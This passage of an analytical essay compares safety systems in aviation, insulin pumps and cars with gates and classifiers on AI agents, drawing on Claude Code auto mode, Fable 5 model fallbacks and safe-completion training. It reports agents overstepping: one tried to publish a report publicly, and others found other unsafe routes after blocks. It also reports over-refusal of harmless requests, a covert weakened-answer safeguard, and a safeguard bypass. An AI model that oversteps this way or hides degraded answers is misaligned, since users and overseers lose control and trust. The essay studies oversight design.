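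The paper compares 389 matching episodes run with and without each gate to see whether blocking changed the agent's behaviour. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. The paper attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent changing course after a block.

Some of them may have been ordinary variation between runs. In these same three groups of tasks, attacks on the ungated agent succeeded 45 times in the first run and 38 times in the second, although the set-up was meant to be the same. The mathematical argument that feedback matters doesn't depend on these counts, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

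*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking tool calls that fail exact checks can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. The checks are short programs that compare the details of each call with the contents of a database. They can keep a task from becoming impossible to finish by refusing a call that would silently corrupt the data. Substitution may therefore have less lost work to recover at a company that can write its rules as exact checks than at one that relies on a fallible judge.

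## When people switch a safety system off

Fighter pilots, people with diabetes and car drivers use automatic systems that they can switch off if they find them annoying. Their behaviour gives some idea of why people leave such systems on. It may be because the system acts instead of refusing or warning, or because it seldom interrupts them without good reason.

### A system that ranks avoiding collisions last

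Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, compares the jet's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. The pilot is therefore the untrusted component, and can also switch the system off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' aims in order of priority:

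1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions comes third, although it is the system's whole purpose. Even a system that could prevent every collision would not prevent any if pilots found it so intrusive that they flew with it off.

The designers had seen pilots switch off earlier systems that only gave warnings. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues credit such warnings with greatly reducing ground collisions across aviation, but also report that needless warnings led pilots to turn the systems off. Warnings also can't help a pilot who is unconscious or has lost track of which way is up. A US defence study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though numerous warning systems had been added.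 Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### The nuisance budget

To keep the system from impeding the mission, the designers had to find out when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up unnecessary. In test flights in 1997, pilots flew toward the ground in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so sooner or later than they intended.

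The engineers used the results to define a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds, counted back from the last moment in a dive when a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. Pilots accepted a recovery that began within this window but regarded an earlier one as a nuisance.

Earlier designers had used height above the ground instead of time. But a jet descending at 100 m/s loses 150 m in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 200 m/s loses 300 m. If the system always left the same spare height, it would intervene too early for the slower jet or leave too little margin for the faster one.

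The nuisance budget also limits how much uncertainty the system can allow for. Possible errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the jet's recovery each require the system to act a little earlier, and these margins must total no more than 1.5 seconds. For example, if the map could be wrong by 60 m and the jet is descending at 200 m/s, the map alone takes up 0.3 seconds. If the margins needed for safety total more than 1.5 seconds, the engineers have to improve the map or the sensors, because triggering earlier would exceed the budget.

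The designers thus made tolerable interruptions a core requirement, whereas ASTM F3269 only recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The test flights also explain why warnings had failed. Even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning has to come at least two seconds before the last possible moment. That is half a second earlier than pilots will accept. A warning that is right about the danger can still annoy a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a ground-collision warning free of nuisance alerts, so the recovery has to be automatic.

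This makes the two explanations for acceptance hard to separate in the F-16. Auto GCAS seldom acts needlessly because it can wait until the last moment, and it can wait that long only because it doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to react.

The recovery also has to be forceful, because a gentle one would have to start sooner. This seems to contradict a racing-simulator experiment by Oh, Lidard and colleagues, in which drivers felt more in control with small, early corrections than with abrupt, late ones. The difference may be that fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so early corrections would interfere with much of their ordinary flying. A last-second recovery interferes only when a crash is near.

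### What pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests, because a display showed them when it was about to act, and because it recovered with a wings-level pull-up at 5 g, as they had learned to do themselves.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives more detail from the same group. Pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their trust had changed. They tended to trust the system too little at first, and with experience their trust rose to just below the level its performance justified. Most said they would accept a system that did the whole job and told them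 afterwards what it had done. This is striking because their training emphasises self-reliance, and it suggests that losing control for a few seconds is not intolerable in itself.

The interviews are weak evidence about ordinary pilots. The 15 interviewees had helped to develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more favourable towards it. Interviews also can't show which feature led the interviewees to trust the system.

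Not everyone supported Auto GCAS during its 30 years of development. Some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need such a system. Several test pilots said it would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves. Gossip also spread that the system didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Supporters therefore promoted Auto GCAS as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety. Pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. None of this resistance concerned false alarms, so a low false-trip rate may be necessary for acceptance but not enough.

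The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS in 2014. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots about it. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because they had heard of lives it had saved. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors toward the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2019) surveyed 142 operational pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how they used it. Ease of use was also related to perceived usefulness, but less strongly. The survey can't show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or the reverse.

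By December 2026, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also begin installing it.

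Deciding what counts as a save is partly a matter of judgment. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. Lockheed Martin considered only one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three.

Every save shows that the system was on when a pilot needed it. But the total can't show how often pilots fly with it off, because a count of saves leaves out crashes that happen with the system off. The record is therefore good evidence that the fallback works but only indirect evidence that pilots leave the system on. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected a single false fly-up to make pilots turn the system off. The record does suggest that this pilot was right to worry about false fly-ups, and the designers built the system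 around the same concern.

### Flying lower because the system is there

When people trust a fallback, the risk is instead that they leave it on and rely on it too much. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. Pilots have a professional incentive to use every tool they have, so they might treat the system as an aid to aggressive flying instead of a last resort.

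As a collision with the ground approaches, two arrowheads move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display, and the automatic pull-up begins when they meet. The arrowheads help pilots anticipate the takeover or avoid it by pulling up first. But they also show how much closer to the ground the pilot can fly, which could encourage pilots to fly lower. The test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default. Those who helped develop the system generally wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

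The better a fallback works, the more extra risk people would have to take to cancel its benefit. Auto GCAS's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past accident records. If it did rescue 98% of aircraft in danger, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to crash as often as they would without it. If a fallback worked only half the time, getting into danger twice as often would cancel the benefit.

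However, the 98% figure might not hold if pilots changed their behaviour. It is based on accidents among pilots who had no such system, and Lyons and colleagues note that the design assumes people will fly as they did before. A pilot who deliberately flies lower and faster through mountains may create situations that the old accidents did not include. Monitoring how often the fallback acts could reveal such a change before anyone crashes, because the number of justified takeovers would rise.

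People can also come to rely too much on everyday automation. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilot and the loss of hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with the ground. Similarly, the neural networks that had trained with filters failed without them.

### Two takeovers an hour in a small aircraft

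Substituting a safe action doesn't guarantee that people will tolerate the system. In an FAA-sponsored study, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a ground collision avoidance system that NASA had designed for small private aircraft (*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*).

They first simulated more than 60,000 situations involving a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The system took over in nearly 50,000 of them and avoided a crash in about 98.5% of those cases. Many of the failures happened at very low speed in steep mountains, where perhaps no manoeuvre could have prevented a crash.

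They then used recorded tracks of Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles to calculate when the system would have taken over. The tracks covered 8,241 flights and about 3,377 hours between January and April 2021. None of the flights ended in a collision, but the system would have intervened at least once in 34% of them. In total it would have intervened 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour.

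Most of these takeovers would have happened near runways. A normal landing is a descent toward the ground, so a system that compares the flight path with the terrain can easily mistake it for an impending crash. Many of the flights were lessons in which a student touched down and took off again several times, and some would have had five or more takeovers. A sudden climb or turn during a landing could also be dangerous, and would then break the first of the F-16 designers' rules as well as the second.

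NASA's software already included a remedy, which was to ignore apparent threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. The table shows how well this worked on flights recorded in March.

| | Runway zones off | Runway zones on |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with at least one takeover | 60% | 34% |
| Total takeovers | 3,482 | 1,819 |

Most of the remaining takeovers happened just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring threats anywhere within a set distance of a runway instead. That would probably remove many more false trips, but the system would also miss real dangers in a larger area where aircraft fly low.

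The figure of two takeovers an hour is an estimate. The recorded tracks did not include the aircraft's bank angle, so Hook and colleagues had to calculate it without being able to allow for wind. Errors in the recorded position caused some of the apparent takeovers. A few others were probably justified, for example when a pilot practised an emergency landing away from any runway. The figure is also an average over very different flights. Two thirds would have had no takeover at all, and the rate would have been much higher in flying lessons than on ordinary trips.

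Flight tests of related NASA software gave a more favourable result. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, report few needless interventions in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, which included low flying and airport approaches. Two takeovers an hour would have meant more than 120. Both results could be correct, because the software versions differed and a planned test programme probably involved fewer repeated practice landings than are flown at a busy training airport.

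The simulations suggest that the system could wait longer before taking over, because most takeovers left a comfortable gap above the ground. The software already tries to delay by tracking three escape routes (climbing to the left, straight ahead or to the right) and acting only when the last one is about to become unusable. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system favours protection over avoiding nuisance takeovers, and that its designers may need to give up some protection to balance the two.

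They did not test how pilots would react, because they only calculated the takeovers. But LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that are prone to false alarms, and conclude that pilots will use an automatic system only if it does better than those warnings. They also say the pilot must be able to disconnect it at once, so any such system will have an off switch within reach.

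In a simulator study at MIT, pilots chose less automation as false alarms became more frequent, but they seldom chose none. If real pilots behave the same way, a system with intermediate settings could keep some protection that they would lose if they could only switch it on or off. Counting only the people who switch a system off would also underestimate availability pressure, because others will have turned it down.

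### Insulin pumps that hand the work back

Two generations of Medtronic insulin pump both substitute a safe action when something goes wrong, but they interrupt their users at different rates. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their bodies don't supply enough. One of the pumps, the MiniMed 670G, uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background flow of insulin automatically, but users still have to enter their meals.

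The pump's fallback has two stages. If the pump can't rely on the sensor, it first delivers insulin at a fixed rate that should be safe without current glucose readings. This stage lasts up to 90 minutes on the 670G. If the problem continues, the pump returns to manual mode, in which it follows preset rates and the user has to make any adjustments.

The first stage gives the user time, but in the second the user may have to prick a finger, test the blood and enter the result, perhaps in the middle of the night, to stay in automatic mode or return to it. Waymo's cars had a similar weakness when they waited for remote operators at dark traffic lights.

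*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who used the 670G. By 12 months, 26 of them, about a third, had stopped using automatic mode, most often because of problems with the sensor. The system had kept their insulin flowing throughout, but using it took too much effort.

The later MiniMed 780G did much better. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 4,120 users, who typically spent over 94% of their time in automatic mode. Their pumps left that mode only about once a week.

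The figures for the two pumps are not directly comparable. The 670G figure counts people who gave up, while the 780G figure describes people who were still using automatic mode and whose pumps had uploaded data. Someone who stopped using the 780G after a week would hardly affect the second figure.

The FLAIR trial is a fairer test because the same people tried both designs. In *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults with Type 1 Diabetes*, Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues (2021) gave 113 people aged 14 to 29 the 670G for 12 weeks and an early form of the newer 780G for another 12, in random order. Participants spent more time in automatic mode with the newer system, and their glucose was in the target range 67% of the time, compared with 63% on the 670G.

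Besides interrupting users less, the newer system automatically gives extra doses when glucose is too high and can aim for a lower glucose level. Participants may have stayed in automatic mode because it bothered them less, because it controlled their diabetes better, or because the pump itself ended automatic mode less often. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks and gave participants regular support, whereas many people gave up the 670G over the course of a year.

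The comparison is still evidence against the idea that substitution alone keeps people from switching a system off. Both pumps fall back to a fixed safe rate and then to manual mode, so substitution can't explain why people used one more than the other. More plausible explanations are how often each pump fell back to the safe rate and how soon the user then had to take over.

### What drivers leave on

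Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by car insurers, have checked the settings of cars brought to dealers for servicing, which avoids relying on what drivers say they do. Reagan and McCartt (2016), in *Observed Activation Status of Lane Departure Warning and Forward Collision Warning of Honda Vehicles at Dealership Service Centers*, looked at 184 Hondas that had both kinds of warning. The forward collision warning was on in all but one of them, but the lane departure warning was on in only about a third.

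The difference likely comes from how often each system warned the driver. A car can touch a lane marking many times on an ordinary trip, for example when the driver moves over to give a cyclist more room, but it seldom comes close to hitting the vehicle in front. Drivers may also consider a crash warning more important than a lane warning. Automatic control can't explain the difference, because neither system took control of the car.

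*Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies – Are They Used?* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in 983 vehicles from several manufacturers. Front crash prevention, which in some cars brakes automatically, was on in 93% of the vehicles that had it. Lane systems, some of which steer the car back into its lane, were on in 51%. Automatic braking evidently doesn't lead most people to turn the system off, even though it intervenes more abruptly than a warning, but many drivers still turned off lane systems despite the automatic steering in some of them.

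A car's settings at a service show only whether a system was on that day. Some drivers may never have found the menu that turns a system off, and others may not have known that it was off. But these possibilities apply to both kinds of system, so they can't easily explain why drivers treated the two Honda warnings so differently.

### Acting, or seldom acting needlessly

The table lists these cases. The entries for how often the Honda warnings sounded needlessly are inferred from how the warnings work, not measured.

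| System | Takes action itself | Needless interruptions | What users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Yes | Rare by design | Pilots generally trusted it |
| Earlier ground collision warnings | No | Common | Pilots often ignored or disabled them |
| MiniMed 670G | Yes | Common | About a third of users in one study gave up automatic mode within a year |
| MiniMed 780G | Yes | About one exit a week, for any reason | Continuing users spent over 94% of their time in automatic mode |
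| Honda forward collision warning | No | Probably rare | Nearly all drivers left it on |
| Honda lane departure warning | No | Probably common | About two thirds of cars had it off |

People's acceptance of a safety system is more closely related to how often it interrupts them than to whether it acts. Many users gave up the 670G, which did act, while almost all drivers kept using the Honda collision warning, which only gave warnings.

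This comparison is inconclusive because it covers different machines and different people. The systems that interrupted least also tended to protect against the most frightening dangers or to bring the clearest benefit. The survey of F-16 pilots suggests that perceived usefulness matters too, and people may tolerate more false trips from a system that prevents a fatal crash than from one that prevents a scratched door. None of these studies kept the number of needless interruptions the same while changing only what the system did when it intervened.

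The table also has no example of a gate that only blocks. Such a gate stops the work until someone finds another way, while a warning lets the person carry on. People might tolerate fewer false trips from a gate than from a warning, in which case substitution would help more than the table suggests.

Acting does help when it lets a system intervene later or less often. Auto GCAS could fit within the nuisance budget only because it did not have to wait for the pilot to react. The benefit depends on the fallback resolving the problem. Auto GCAS returns control of a flying aircraft to the pilot within seconds, while the 670G could return control after 90 minutes with the problem unsolved. Acting can also make a mistake worse, as it did when Cruise's car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. A needless warning briefly irritates a driver, but a needless climb during a landing could cause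 the accident that the system was meant to prevent.

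## Whether substitution lowers the pressure on gates for AI agents

Pilots, people with diabetes and drivers seem to have judged safety systems largely by how often the systems interrupted them needlessly. In software, a company can keep the same check and change only what happens after it fires, so it should be easier to isolate the effect of substitution. Since 2025, AI companies have tried several arrangements with their users and published some of the results.

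### What a false trip costs

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the pressure to loosen a gate is

pressure = false trips per task × cost of each false trip.

A block takes 10 minutes of a person's time, because they have to notice the stalled task and finish it by hand. A substitute that serves the task takes 2 minutes, for instance to look over a draft and send it. A substitute that doesn't serve the task takes 12 minutes, because the person has to find out what the gate did and then do the work anyway.

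If the substitute serves the task a fraction s of the time, its average cost in minutes is

2s + 12(1 − s) = 12 − 10s.

This is less than 10 only if s is more than 0.2, so substitution helps if the substitute is useful more than a fifth of the time. The break-even point depends heavily on how much harm a useless substitute does. If it wasted 20 minutes instead of 12, the substitute would have to be useful more than 56% of the time.

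The gain can also disappear if designers respond by tolerating more false trips.

| Substitute serves the task | Average cost | Rise in false trips that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 10 minutes | None |
| 50% | 7 minutes | 43% |
| 70% | 5 minutes | 100% |
| 90% | 3 minutes | 233% |

Substitution can give designers a reason to make a gate intervene more often. If an intervention doesn't affect what happens later, the blocking rule in *What Can Be Enforced?* is to intervene when the probability of a violation is at least w/(λ + w), where w is the loss from stopping a harmless action and λ is the weight of a violation. With w at 5 and λ at 50, the threshold is about 9%. If substitution halves w, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the gate starts to intervene on actions it used to allow. Some of those actions are real violations, so the extra interventions add protection,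 but users may end up as irritated as before.

### Approving commands without reading them

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval.

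Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. During the task, Anthropic changed one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. People might be more careful with their own code, but that would not easily explain why refusals fell during a session.

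Many users had also loosened the gate. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. In 5% of cases the rule allowed any command, and in another 43% it was broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. These figures are the clearest measurement of availability pressure on an AI agent's gate, and they come from a gate that stops and asks the user for permission.

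The replacement, called auto mode, asks users for approval much less often. It allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without a check. A language-model classifier judges most other actions from the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. Entering auto mode also suspends the broadest rules users had written, so the commands they covered go to the classifier again.

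In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, the classifier's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecked flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

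### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false positive therefore leads to "a single retry" instead of ending the session. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

Strictly speaking, this is blocking with feedback, because the agent proposes the next action rather than a trusted fallback supplying it. The classifier then judges that action, much as ARGUS does. This second check matters because an agent's own substitute can be worse than doing nothing. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do.

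Evidence from the company that sells auto mode suggests that it relieves the pressure. The software company Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. About 10% of sessions at Gusto have included a refusal since mid-May 2026, so the gate is still intervening. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes, although the most productive programmers may have been the first to try it.

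It is also unclear how much of the relief comes from letting the agent continue, because auto mode also removed most of the prompts. A developer who spends five seconds on each of 250 prompts loses about 21 minutes. At the measured rate, auto mode would wrongly block about one of 250 harmless actions. Even if that block wasted 10 minutes, the developer would still save time. We lack a figure for how often people in auto mode still switch the checks off, to compare with the quarter of sessions in which people did so before.

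OpenAI gives more conventional advice to developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It recommends gates that deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for human review, and refuse when no review is available.

### Answers from a weaker model

Chat systems offer an example closer to Simplex. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers flagged requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as the fallback and answered them. Nobody had proved its answers safe, but Anthropic relied on the older model being less able to help an attacker.

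At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the safeguards initially diverted almost all biology questions. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company set a much larger safety margin for cybersecurity than at any earlier launch.

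This looks like the rebound in the cost model, in which designers accept more false trips because each one does less harm. But the evidence doesn't establish the cause. Fable 5 was also more capable and therefore more dangerous, which would have justified a wider margin even without a fallback.

Outside pressure then widened the margin further. Three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Gates face pressure to block more as well as pressure to keep the system available, and in this case the pressure to block more was stronger.

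In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to recognise more harmless questions, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model. At Fable 5.1's launch, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's, though Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

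On a favourable reading, the fallback let a very cautious gate stay in place while engineers made it more accurate. But Fable 5's users couldn't switch the classifiers off, so they could only complain or use another model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions among the complaints about Fable 5 that Opus 5 addressed.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a switch from Opus 5 or its successor Opus 5.5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, the classifier may fire again, which resembles chattering in a Simplex system. Content the user didn't write can also trigger a switch, because the classifiers check files and search results that the model reads.

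Users of these two models can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. This lets them choose between substitution and blocking with the same classifier, which was not possible in the aircraft and insulin-pump studies. The share who choose each would be informative, although many people keep the default setting. A fairer test would assign the starting setting at random and count how many people changed it.

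OpenAI has moved away from automatic switching in its coding agent, Codex. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a commentator's article from April, reports that Codex sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the older GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. Users reported dozens of false positives, and repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead describes pausing the answer while an automated check runs. The answer then continues, or the system tells the user it can't be shown. During the pause, the user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model. Users probably mind a weaker model less when they choose it themselves.

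### Downgrades that users couldn't see

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could move ChatGPT conversations to a different model when they touched on sensitive or emotional subjects. Willison (2025) reproduced the company's explanation that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Many paying users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reports that users could not turn the system off.

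Fable 5 allows a closer comparison because it had visible and hidden substitutions at the same time. Users saw a notice when the weaker model took over requests about cybersecurity and biology. For requests about developing the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 itself gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the hidden substitution to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

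The visible safeguards, which intervened much more often, also drew criticism. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". But Anthropic kept them, and it dropped the hidden version within two days. This suggests that people's tolerance depends on more than how often they are interrupted. Some of the anger was about the restriction itself, though. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but wanted the company to drop that category of refusals entirely.

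A hidden substitute can also waste far more time than the 12 minutes in the model. A programmer who doesn't know that a weaker model answered may spend a day looking for a mistake in the wrong place, while one who knows can discount the answer or go elsewhere.

Announcing every substitution, as Anthropic now does, makes each false positive less damaging but may make false positives more common. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and few false positives. After the change, the company told Goldman that users might see more false positives.

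### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI has compared refusal with a partial substitute under controlled conditions. It trained its earlier models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows the weakness of this approach with a technical question about igniting fireworks, which could come from a display organiser or a bomb maker. The older model o3 treated the request as harmless and gave exact currents and components. GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, withheld the specifications but offered safety standards to consult, a checklist of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

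Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the training works. One model scores an answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose a full but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules permit.

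To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal behaviour, without knowing which version had written which answer.

| | Trained to refuse | Trained to answer partially |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
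| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Clearly unsafe answers were a third less common with the new training. In a separate but similar comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risks, the answers were equally safe and more helpful.

An automatic grader rated the new method slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The grader's helpfulness scale also somewhat favours the new method, because it gives plain refusals the lowest score and rewards safe alternatives. The human reviewers used their own judgement, so their preference is stronger evidence.

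This is the best controlled evidence that people prefer a partial substitute to a refusal, but it concerns answers rather than actions. A partial explanation can be useful in a way that half a bank transfer usually isn't. The reviewers also didn't have to rely on the answers for their own work, and nobody measured whether they would have tried to get round the safeguard. The model writes the substitute itself, and no separate gate checks it.

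### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

Even a justified intervention can leave a task unfinished, and a count of false trips doesn't include those tasks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* measures success as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. In one study it covers, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that use tools to carry out transactions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study and, according to the survey, needs independent replication.

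The result counts against plain blocking, but it doesn't show that substitution would do better. A gate that replaced each unsafe action with a harmless one could produce the same outcome, for example by saving emails as drafts that nobody opens.

What happens after a failed action seems to matter. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) had a small language model turn requests into calendar events, and some of the requests were missing details. When details were missing, a system that retried after each failure never succeeded, because it used up all its turns without getting any new information. A system that asked for the missing details succeeded every time. With a second model, the system that asked did less well at first, because it sometimes requested details it already had. The experiment was small and did not test safety, but an agent that receives only a refusal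 may be in the same position as the system that kept retrying.

Some newer gates can put an action on hold instead of allowing or blocking it, though a hold still interrupts the work. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this when risk has built up over several steps, even if no single step looks alarming. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a work folder and then create a public link to it. In a live test, the gate reached a safety rate of about 73% and preserved about 90% of the agent's usefulness, the best balance among the gates tested.

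ARGUS compared blocking with and without guidance on the same tasks, and some agents finished more of them with guidance. No published experiment appears to also include a gate that rewrites the action. Such an experiment would have to use the same classifier and threshold throughout, and record how many tasks the agents finished and how many users loosened the gate.

### Attention, lost signals and tasks with no substitute

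Fewer interruptions could improve safety as well as convenience. If people refuse fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, a gate that handles routine cases itself may leave them more attentive to the rest. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people object when a question seems worth their time. But this works only if the substitutes don't create a backlog of held payments, which people may also approve without reading.

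Substitution can also hide a faulty agent, as it did with the robots that trained under safety filters. If an office assistant repeatedly tries to delete the wrong folder, and the gate moves the folder to recoverable storage each time, nobody complains, so nobody repairs the assistant. Blocking the deletions would expose the fault much sooner.

Companies can address this by raising an alarm when substitutions become frequent. Claude Code's limit of three refusals in a row serves a similar purpose. Users can also complain if they can see the substitutions, as they did about Codex. But an alarm helps only if someone acts on it, and people have less reason to act when nothing has stopped. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem for outsiders, who must either test the model without its classifiers, which the public can't use, or test it with them and measure something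 the company can change at any time.

The hardest objection to answer is that many digital tasks have no useful safe substitute. A toxicologist, for example, may have no use for an answer from a model chosen because it knows less toxicology. Anthropic's own systems sometimes refuse without offering a substitute. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their internal reasoning and don't pass the request to another model. Flagged requests from other companies' software also stop unless the developer has set up a fallback.

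Preventing the false trip is a better remedy for some of these users. Anthropic and OpenAI let eligible security professionals and biology researchers apply for access with fewer restrictions. This helps people who can prove who they are and what they are working on, but not a student with the same question.

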